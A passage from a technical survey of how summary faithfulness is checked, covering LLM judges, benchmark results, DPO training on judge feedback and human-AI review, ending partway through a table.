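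| Judge | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 77.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 79.8 |

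Reasoning raised DeepSeek's average over the four sets from 72.4 to 84.6. No judge was best on all four sets, and GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-4o on XSum.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested language model judges on summaries of dialogue. A summariser has to rewrite several turns between two speakers as a third-person account, so it can confuse who said what, or in which order. Llama 3.3 summarised 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two trained annotators checked every summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. About 70% of the summaries had at least one unsupported claim.

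Four models then judged every sentence five times, and the researchers combined the verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries, in percent.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported claim | 67.2 | 68.4 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Wrong speaker | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
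| Details wrongly linked | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Invented statement by a speaker | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Added explanation | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |

Every judge performed close to chance at detecting changed meaning. This category covers exaggeration, misread idioms, questions that the summary turns into statements, and substitutions such as "tofu" for "mushroom". Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate more change than the annotators did, and they describe their own labels for this error as moderately harsh. If so, part of the low score reflects disagreement about what counts as paraphrase. The size of that part is unknown because they did not examine the judges' reasoning.

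For unsupported claims of any type, three of the four judges did worse at picking out the sentence with the error than at judging the whole summary. Their balanced accuracy by sentence was 60.6% for GPT-5, 62.5% for Claude and 56.5% for Qwen. Llama scored 63.3% by sentence, slightly better than it did on whole summaries.

There seem to be no published tests of 2026's frontier models as judges of summaries. The closest results come from other tasks. In *SciTrue* (2026), a set of models that came to include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 checked scientific claims against tables and figures. In one set of runs, combining the three strongest models gave 72.2% accuracy on pairs of claims, while pooling all eight lowered it to 66.2% because the weaker ones added noise. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on whether a cited page supports a statement.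 F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, but all the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Approving too readily

In the story experiment, Claude 3 passed 95% of the summaries when asked for a single verdict. Newer models can also be lenient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used two Claude models to look for added claims in answers that were supposed to rely on a supplied text. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge of the same answers, the measured rate of added claims rose from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model's answers and from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's own.

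A stronger judge is one remedy, though a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Better evidence supports giving the judge labelled examples. Vectara's researchers built FaithJudge, which gives the model nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. They tested it on the difficult summaries that Bao and colleagues had collected. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with at best 68.8% for o3-mini without examples. It still missed 74 of 396 unfaithful summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). Majority votes among several models did no better than o3-mini alone.

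The examples probably help because different models make similar mistakes on the same article. But the method can only be used on articles for which someone has already labelled other summaries. It suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but not a hospital that needs to check a summary of today's notes.

### Favouring related models

A judge might favor text from its own model family because the style is familiar, or because it misses the same errors that the writer makes. The Haiku result fits this, since Haiku found far fewer added claims in its own answers than Sonnet did, and the gap was smaller for Llama's answers. But Haiku and Llama also write differently, and Haiku may be worse at spotting the kind of addition it makes. Whatever the reason, the choice of judge clearly affected the ranking. On a related score, Haiku beat Llama by 0.10 with Haiku as judge, but the difference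 was −0.02 with Sonnet as judge, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sonnet belongs to the same family as Haiku, so family membership alone can't explain the result.

Other studies give mixed evidence, and none of it comes from summaries. In *FaithfulBench* (2026), which scores advice to religious users, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated its own advice 0.03 higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Opus also rated a GPT-5.6 model about 0.01 lower than Gemini did, so part of that small gap may exist because Opus generally gives lower scores.

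*SpatialChain* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 to judge nine models' reasoning about images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked two places lower when it was the judge than when GPT-5.6 was, which the paper presents as evidence against family bias. But GPT-5.4 ranked first when GPT-5.6 was the judge and third when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the summariser. Ramnath and colleagues did this for three of their four judges, but the fourth, a Llama model, belonged to the summariser's family. The original FACTS Grounding test combined judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which reduces the effect of any one family's bias but doesn't help with mistakes that all three share.

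### The definition in the prompt

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on the definition of an error. People labeled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not, and judged 499 correct. LLM judges then compared each answer with a short reference answer. The researchers used one prompt to have the judges check whether the reference supported everything in the answer, and another to have them look only for contradictions and false claims, allowing true additions.

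| Judge | Correct answers flagged, support prompt | Correct answers flagged, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 (76%) | 76 (15%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 (51%) | 58 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 (17%) | 54 (11%) |

Tests with GPT-5-mini showed that the definition caused the change, not the length or structure of the prompt.

For someone checking summaries, these "false alarms" may be what the judge should report, because an added claim is unsupported even if it's true. By that standard, GPT-5.4 may have followed the support prompt faithfully, while Claude Opus 4.7 let many true additions pass despite the prompt. The study shows that two strong models can apply the same instruction very differently, but it has no human labels for support, so we can't tell which model was closer to correct.

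A definition of "unsupported" can also be too strict. The automatic measure in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* counts both "I don't have that information" and arithmetic on figures from the text as unsupported claims.

In the dialogue study, Llama 3.1's balanced accuracy ranged from 57.4% to 64.4% depending on which of four definitions the prompt contained. Claude scored highest, 68.4%, with the definitions the annotators had used, and 65.4% with a basic one. GPT-5 gained only about a point. The test had just 57 faithful summaries, so differences this small could be due to chance.

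Valjakka and colleagues recommend that the prompt state whether missing support counts as an error, and that developers test the judge on a small set of human labels made under the same definition. For summaries, the prompt should also say how to treat true additions and simple inferences. A judge may still not apply these distinctions. When FaithJudge could label harmless additions separately, it did so for only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had put in that category.

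### Training a summariser on a judge's verdicts

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used LLM judges to train a summariser. They collected 14,000 texts from seven sources, had 13 models summarise them, and kept about 125,000 summaries with scores from a judge. They then paired high-scoring summaries with clearly lower-scoring ones of the same text.

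They trained Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). If *S*₊ is the better summary of source *D* and *S*₋ the worse one, DPO lowers the loss

−log σ(*β* log [*p*(*S*₊ | *D*) / *p*₀(*S*₊ | *D*)] − *β* log [*p*(*S*₋ | *D*) / *p*₀(*S*₋ | *D*)]),

where *p* is the current model's probability, *p*₀ is the original model's, σ is the logistic function and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model near the original. The loss depends only on which summary the judge preferred. The model therefore learns whatever distinguishes the preferred summaries, whether or not that is faithfulness.

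The researchers compared four kinds of feedback. For the most detailed kind, the judge checked each sentence for faithfulness and each key fact for coverage. Three Mechanical Turk workers per task then evaluated 70 summaries from each model. The table gives the share of faithful sentences, the share of key facts covered, and the share of sentences that conveyed a key fact.

| Summariser | Faithful | Complete | Concise |
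|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Trained on one overall score from an 8B judge | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| Trained on one overall score from a 70B judge | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Trained on three scores from a 70B judge | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| Trained on detailed checks by a 70B judge | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 0.953 | 0.659 | 0.792 |

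With detailed feedback, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 9.8% to 2.0%, lower than that of a model almost nine times as large. The share rose to 13.2% with the weak judge.

Detail may have mattered because overall scores mostly separated language models' summaries from those of older programs such as BART. In the pairs selected using overall scores, language models had written 89% to 95% of the preferred summaries, and older programs had written 61% to 81% of the rejected ones. Training on such pairs mostly teaches a model to write like a language model, which Llama 3 already did. With detailed checks, the older programs' share of the preferred summaries rose to 19%, and their share of the rejected ones fell to 31%.

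The results also depended on what the judge measured. When Song and colleagues trained a model only for completeness, the judge's faithfulness score fell from 0.864 to 0.846. Training only for conciseness raised faithfulness slightly but lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.493.

The human evaluation matters because the automatic one used the same kind of judge that had supplied the training feedback, although the overall trends also held with GPT-4o as the evaluator. But Mechanical Turk workers had passed almost every summary in the story experiment, so they may have missed errors here too. If training made the remaining errors harder to see, the true rate is above 2.0% and the improvement is smaller than it looks.

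Ramnath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oh and colleagues that also uses detailed LLM feedback to improve summarisers through reinforcement learning. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* applies a similar idea to training the judge. The model judges labelled sentences and explains its verdicts, and the developers keep only the judgements that match the labels as training data. This filter would also keep any judgement that matches its label for the wrong reason.

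## How reliable the automatic checks are

The developers of a checker usually choose the summaries they test it on, so their scores don't show whether checkers based on question answering, entailment or a prompted language model work best. A fair comparison would test each checker on the same summaries, with the same human labels and scoring method.

### From human labels to a score

Some raters mark words, some judge each sentence, and some rate the whole summary from 1 to 5. Researchers who combine datasets with these different labels first convert every label to yes or no. *TRUE* did this for eleven datasets, five of which consist of summaries. In SummEval, *TRUE* counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it a 5 for consistency. For FRANK, it uses the majority vote on each sentence, as Pagnoni and colleagues did when they created the dataset. By these rules, 81.6% of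 the SummEval summaries are faithful, but only 33.2% of the FRANK summaries in the test.

Many checkers return a number, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a summary fails. Suppose that a checker gives these scores (invented) to two collections of six summaries:

| | Faithful summaries | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Collection A, close to the source's wording | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 |
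| Collection B, heavily reworded | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives a balanced accuracy of 100% in collection A. In collection B, the same threshold marks all six summaries as failing, and balanced accuracy drops to 50%. No single threshold gets a balanced accuracy above 75% across all twelve summaries.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this choice. The curve plots the share of unfaithful summaries that the checker catches against the share of faithful ones that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random faithful summary scores higher than a random unfaithful one. In the example, AUC is 100% within each collection but 83% over both together, where the faithful summary scores higher in 30 of the 36 pairs. AUC can make a checker look more useful than it is, because someone checking a single summary still needs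 a threshold and may have no labelled summaries to set it with.

The best threshold for a checker, meaning the score above which it counts a summary as faithful, can depend on the kind of summary. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine labelled collections of summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. For every checker that needed a threshold, the best threshold was higher on average for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for XSum summaries. The researchers link this difference to rewording, which lowers a summary's score even when the summary is faithful.

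They also tried a single threshold per checker. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by the newest programs, the trained version of SummaC fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, while QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2%. Separate thresholds should fit better, so some were probably set using too few labelled summaries to be reliable.

### Entailment and questions compared in 2022

*TRUE* compared 12 automatic measures. The table gives the AUC, in percent, of some of them on the five summary collections, with a simple average added. The entailment model and the question-based Q² both used versions of T5 with 11 billion parameters.

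| Checker | FRANK | SummEval | Maynez | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, whole source | 89.4 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 82.7 |
| SummaC, simple version | 89.1 | 81.7 | 71.3 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Q² | 87.8 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 70.9 | 77.9 |
| FactCC | 76.4 | 75.9 | 59.4 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 70.6 |
| QuestEval | 84.0 | 70.1 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
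| Word overlap (F1) | 76.1 | 61.4 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| Mean of the top three checkers' scores | 91.2 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

*TRUE* averages results over nine datasets, including dialogue and paraphrases, and on that average Q² scores 80.7% and the entailment model 81.5%. On summaries alone the gap is almost five points, and nearly all of it comes from the two collections of one-sentence BBC summaries. Maynez and colleagues had already found that question-based checks failed on summaries of this kind.

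The kind of checker matters less than the table may suggest. Q² and QuestEval both use questions, but their scores differ by ten points. When *TRUE* replaced the entailment model with a smaller one, the nine-dataset average fell by 4.7 points, far more than the gap between the entailment model and Q².

Combining the top three checkers helped because they often failed on different texts. *TRUE* found that when the combined score was right even though at least one checker was wrong, only one was wrong in 85% of cases.

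### Newer summarisers and harder errors

AggreFact groups summaries by the age of the program that wrote them. The table shows balanced accuracy (in percent) on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, with thresholds tuned for each collection and age group.

| Checker | Older programs | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
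| SummaC, simple version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT, one yes/no question | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

Older programs, which made obvious errors such as repeating themselves, wrote 2,166 of the 3,100 test summaries. If the three groups were weighted by size, QAFactEval would score about 76%, 14 points above its result for the newest programs. Tang and colleagues conclude that much of the reported progress in checkers was in detecting errors that current summarisers no longer made.

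The XSum results show no such decline. QAFactEval scored higher on summaries from the newest programs (65.9%) than on those from the oldest (60.5%). The best checker for the newest XSum summaries was Goyal and Durrett's, which was trained on human labels from XSum. It scored 73.1% on those summaries but only 59.4% on the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

BART and other models from its time are now old too. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark released with MiniCheck in 2024, pools ten datasets of summaries and other text, including the output of large language models. In late 2025, *HalluGuard* reported average scores on this benchmark of about 77% for both the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither is a 2026 frontier model, so these scores don't show what the best current judges can do.

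An average over ten datasets can also hide large differences between them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives separate results for AggreFact's newest summaries, the summaries in RAGTruth (a collection of language models' output with marked errors), TofuEval's meeting summaries, and FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues designed to be hard. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. Each checker received the whole summary at once.

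| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | Meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| HHEM, open version | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, prompt from FACTS Grounding | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

AlignScore does fairly well on AggreFact but little better than guessing on the other benchmarks. HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, does only moderately well on RAGTruth, even though it was trained partly on other RAGTruth examples. When HHEM judged one claim at a time, its FaithBench score rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, but its AggreFact score fell from 76.6% to 73.2%.

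### Summaries on which checkers disagree

To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues started with texts from Vectara's first leaderboard. Some were meant to trick summarisers, such as a passage that combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Ten language models from eight families had summarised each text. Bao and colleagues ran five checkers on the summaries and kept a text only if the checkers disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 750 summaries of 75 texts.

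The best checker in their test had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. This was RAGAS, a procedure that splits the summary into claims, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o with a simple prompt and the whole summary scored 56.2%. (The 2024 preprint gives a best score of 57.65%, for GPT-4-Turbo, because it did not test RAGAS.)

These scores are low partly because of how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. If two checkers disagree on every summary in a test, exactly one of them is right each time, so their balanced accuracies average 50%, however good both are on ordinary summaries. If five checkers split three to two on a summary, either 60% or 40% of their verdicts are right.

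A checker can score far higher on ordinary summaries than on those where checkers disagree. For example, if checkers disagree on 10% of all summaries, and one checker judges 55% of those and 95% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 91%.

The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, because AlignScore and MiniCheck played no part in choosing the summaries and still scored between 50% and 55%. The errors seem to be hard for checkers in general. For nine of 13 checkers, more than 70% of mistakes came from passing clear, unwanted errors as faithful.

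Disputed cases also lower the scores. Bao and colleagues count "questionable" summaries as unfaithful and "benign" additions as faithful, while *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* excludes both. This difference is probably one reason why o3-mini, with similar prompts, scores 68.8% in the latter but only 58.2% in Bao and colleagues' test.

### Marking the wrong words

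*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) sets the harder task of marking the exact words that are wrong. Its 6,461 texts come from six datasets in which people had marked errors, and three of its nine parts are summaries. Huang and Lane tested seven methods, but MiniCheck and AlignScore can only judge whole sentences, so the word-level comparison covers only the other five. The table gives word-level F1, which combines precision and recall.

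| | FaithBench | RAGTruth | Maynez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of summaries | 745 | 900 | 1,995 |
| Share of words that people marked | 15.4% | 3.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.387 | 0.541 | 0.514 |
| Model trained on RAGTruth | 0.323 | 0.835 | 0.357 |
| FAVA, trained on planted errors | 0.310 | 0.761 | 0.228 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.307 | 0.695 | 0.559 |
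| PsiloQA, trained on answers to questions | 0.225 | 0.053 | 0.547 |

On FaithBench, the only part with summaries from a wide range of language models, no method reached an F1 of 0.4 with its standard settings. About half the words GPT-5-mini marked as wrong were actually wrong (a precision of 0.51), and it found just over a third of the wrong words (a recall of 0.36). Automatic prompt tuning raised its F1 to 0.422.

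The high scores on RAGTruth may overstate how well the programs find errors. F1 is averaged over summaries, and a summary without errors evidently scores 1 if the program marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Errors are rare in RAGTruth, so a program can score well there by marking nothing. FAVA scores 0.761 on RAGTruth but only 0.228 on the Maynez summaries, which contain many errors. This gap is consistent with a program that marks too little.

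Huang and Lane found that trained checkers tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. The model trained on RAGTruth, where errors are rare, marked too few words as errors on other data. The PsiloQA model marked too many; 96% of its training examples contained an error. A checker trained on half faithful and half unfaithful summaries may therefore flag too often in ordinary use.

Checks score higher when they judge whole sentences, but a high score doesn't always show that a check can tell supported sentences from unsupported ones. On the Maynez summaries, PsiloQA scored 0.906, GPT-5-mini 0.885 and MiniCheck 0.875. Each summary is one sentence, and 91% contain a marked error, so a program that flagged every sentence would score about 0.91.

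A checker can find the right sentence but mark too many words in it, as GPT-5-mini did with one FaithBench summary. The source says that about 55% of the University of Mississippi's undergraduates come from Mississippi. The summary describes a student body that is "55% undergraduate". GPT-5-mini marked all the words that people had marked, plus twice as many others, so its score was perfect by sentence, but by word it had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.33.

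Strict word matching also penalises harmless differences in where a marked passage begins and ends. Across all nine parts, GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the passages people marked. Huang and Lane attribute many of the missed passages to errors in the human labels.

### What moves a checker's score

Summaries in these benchmarks differ in length, style and number of errors, any of which could affect a score. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) removed most of these differences by having crowd workers make one small change to a human-written summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article. In one summary, football clubs want to boost their quota of "homegrown" players, which a worker changed to "foreign" players. Of the 889 pairs of original and altered summaries, 693 have a type of error that the workers were told to introduce, and 196 have a type they chose themselves.

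The table covers the 693 pairs. The middle column gives the percentage of pairs in which the altered summary got the lower score, and the last column gives the AUC over all the summaries, also as a percentage.

| Checker | Altered version scored lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| Goyal and Durrett's checker | 87.9 | 63.7 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| QuestEval | 78.6 | 62.0 |
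| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2, shared word pairs | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 |

BARTScore, which uses the probability a BART model assigns to a summary given its article, nearly always scored the altered summary lower than the original. But it was poor at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries of different articles. This happens when an error changes the score less than other differences between summaries do. If an error lowers one summary's score from 0.90 to 0.85 and another's from 0.50 to 0.45, the checker ranks both pairs correctly but scores the first altered summary well above the second correct one. Such a checker could help choose between two nearly identical summaries, but not decide whether a single summary is faithful.

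The AUCs may be slightly too low because some of the original summaries may already have contained errors. Even so, most checkers did clearly worse here than on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries that Wang and colleagues collected, where summarisation programs made the errors.

People can also write errors that take background knowledge to detect. In one article, thieves entered a vault through an elevator shaft that several businesses used. Nine of 12 measures gave the summary a lower score when a worker changed "communal elevator shaft" to "communal staircase", but only four did when another worker changed "communal" to "private".

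The pairs also show how much checkers depend on shared words. ROUGE-2 lowered its score for 77.7% of extrinsic errors, which bring in words from outside the article, but for only 57.1% of intrinsic ones. QAFactEval's figures were much closer together, at 88.1% and 84.7%, so it must do more than match words.

*TRUE* included a more direct test, using pairs of sentences that have nearly the same words but may differ in meaning. In one pair, Tommy Lee is the producer and Michael Beinhorn the drummer in the first sentence, and their roles are swapped in the second. Word overlap had an AUC of 51.1%, barely better than guessing, while the large entailment model had 86.4% and Q² had 89.7%. FactCC had only 64.0%, although its training data included swapped names.

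On other material, counting the words a text shares with its source works surprisingly well. Word overlap had an AUC of 86.4% on BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies in which unfaithful replies shared far fewer words with the source than faithful ones. The large entailment model scored 82.6% there and Q² 79.7%. Schmidtová and colleagues also found that word overlap could beat trained checkers on hotel descriptions. A developer should therefore test word overlap on the same summaries before concluding that a checker does more than match words.

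The checkers also seem less reliable on long sources. In *TRUE*, the AUC of the three best checkers fell on sources longer than about 200 words and punctuation marks, though the large entailment model and Q² kept an AUC above 82.5% even on sources longer than 500. The long sources were mostly news articles and the short ones mostly single facts or sentences, so some of the fall may come from the type of text rather than its length.

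### True and false alarms in 1,000 summaries

Suppose a company checks 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain an error. A checker with a recall of 60% catches 30 of those 50 and misses 20. If its precision is 50%, it also raises 30 false alarms, so staff have to review 60 summaries. Of the 940 that pass, 20 still contain an error, an error rate of 2.1% compared with 5% before the check.

This checker passes 96.8% of the faithful summaries, which brings its balanced accuracy to 78.4%, close to the best averages on the benchmarks. But checkers with the same balanced accuracy can behave very differently, as the table shows.

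| | Strict threshold for raising an alarm | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 78.4% | 96% |
| True alarms | 30 | 39 | 48 |
| False alarms | 30 | 205 | 372 |
| Precision | 50% | 16% | 11% |
| Errors among the summaries that pass | 20 of 940 | 11 of 756 | 2 of 580 |

Missing 20 errors may be acceptable for a news digest. For patients' notes, it could be worth reviewing 420 summaries to find 48 errors, since the alternative is to reread all 1,000.

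A checker's precision on a benchmark does not predict its precision on the company's summaries, because benchmarks contain a much larger share of errors. On FaithBench, where about two thirds of the clear cases were unfaithful, FaithJudge had a precision of 92%. If it had the same recall (81%) and wrongly flagged the same share of faithful summaries (13%) among the company's 1,000, it would flag about 41 unfaithful summaries and 126 faithful ones, a precision of 24%. The company's summaries would probably be easier to judge than FaithBench's, but for 92% precision at the same recall, FaithJudge could wrongly flag only three or four of the 950 faithful ones.

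## Raters and models working together

Human raters overlook errors and automatic checkers raise false alarms, so it makes sense to combine the two. Usually, a model suggests possible errors and a person decides which are real. The person can reject false alarms, and the suggestions may draw attention to lines the person would have missed. In another version, the model only finds the source passages relevant to a claim, and the person judges the claim. Neither version catches an error that both the model and the person miss, and a wrong but persuasive suggestion can lead a person to abandon a correct verdict.

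### Critiques written by a model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the first version at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. Raters then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, ranked by how helpful the model estimated each to be, and could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

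Each text had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person working honestly, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Six raters new to the text judged one summary each. Each summary had one rater with help and one without. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and there was no time limit.

Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. The people who had hidden the flaws also judged the raters' other critiques. They found 73% valid without help and 71% with it, so raters were hardly less selective when they had help. But raters with help wrote more critiques, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

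Only part of this gain concerns unsupported claims. Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out, and critiques about accuracy increased only modestly. Even with the model's help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

The suggestions also seem to have replaced some of the raters' own searching. Raters with help found about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters, but they adopted about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters found in total. So they must have written only about half as many of their own, perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones.

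### Evidence beside each claim

In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built a tool that shows the source and the summary side by side. (Kundan Krishna is not the Krishna of *LongEval*.) When the user moves to a summary sentence, the tool highlights the source sentences that support it. It also marks unsupported words in red and suggests corrections. In one conversation, a doctor mentioned that chocolate might be causing a patient's blood sugar problems. GPT-4 wrote in its summary that the patient had recently been eating more unhealthily, and the tool marked this as unsupported.

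For a user trial, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise BBC articles and then add subtle errors, such as a changed name or number. Twenty-three people took a qualifying task, and the four best then had three minutes to check each of 96 summaries, half of them with the tool's suggestions. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it.

That gain is about what one would expect if the users added the tool's findings to their own. In a separate evaluation, the tool found 55% of the wrong words in summaries of BBC articles. If the tool and the users missed errors independently, together they would find 83% of them (1 − 0.378 × 0.45).

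The trial counted only planted errors, and its sample of four selected people was small. Krishna and colleagues don't report the users' precision, so it is unclear how many wrong suggestions they accepted. The users also saw the evidence and the suggested corrections together. The corrections may account for most of the benefit, since highlighting alone did not make raters more accurate in *LongEval*.

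### When the help is wrong

Later trials on other tasks compared cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people check facts on which a model was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the model had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not clearly different from the 61.5% they reached without help. No other form of help in the study improved accuracy when the verdict was right without reducing it when the verdict was wrong.

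*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 items on which a model had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper interprets the difference as a sign of overreliance. That interpretation seems too strong, because people did no worse with wrong help than with no help, and wrong help could hardly have been as useful as correct help.

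*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gives clearer evidence of harm. Participants checked information that an AI system had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let them work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. Claude's critiques may have had the same effect in one of the smaller trials of the story experiment, separate from the trial that used GPT-4's list of possible errors. One of Claude's critiques dismissed a real error as minor. Showing raters a quoted passage seems safer than giving them an argument for a verdict, although none of these three trials used summaries.

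### Rechecking the DeFacto labels

Researchers have used the same arrangement to look for mistakes in existing labels. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, researchers took 1,150 summaries labelled unfaithful and 500 labelled faithful from DeFacto, a 2023 collection in which people explained the errors they found. They had GPT-4o propose as many errors as possible, telling it that each summary contained errors, apparently even when it was labelled faithful. They then discarded the false proposals.

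They found errors in 128 of the 500 "faithful" summaries, or 26%. Across the whole collection, the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. They also dropped 181 summaries because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real. In one, the source said "the time came" for the astronaut Chris Hadfield's departure from the space station, and the summary said he had left. The published totals imply that 88 of the dropped summaries had been labeled "faithful". If all 88 were unfaithful, 43% of the "faithful" labels would be wrong.

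Four models then had to describe every error in the corrected collection. The table gives their results when they reasoned before answering.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

All four are old models now. GPT-4o was used both to propose the extra errors and to check whether each description matched a recorded error. Any advantage this gave it can't have been large, because Claude still outperformed it.

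GPT-4o's misses are a bigger concern for the recheck. In a sample of 150 errors that it missed, 102 were details that were true but not in the source. When people replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, such as London with another British city, GPT-4o detected 88% of the false versions. It evidently misses unsupported claims when they match facts it learned in training. The corrected labels therefore probably still omit some true additions, because only the original raters could have caught those that GPT-4o did not propose as errors.

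### Rechecking QAGS and SummEval

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* rechecked two collections of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 235 from QAGS and 1,600 from SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason, and quoted the first unsupported words they found. A summary counted as disputed if either model disagreed with the existing label. Two of the paper's authors reviewed all 41 disputed summaries from QAGS and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

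When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS (71%) and 55 of 63 in SummEval (87%). The rate differed greatly between the two possible verdicts. The table combines both collections, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Who disagreed | "Unfaithful" verdicts upheld | "Faithful" verdicts upheld |
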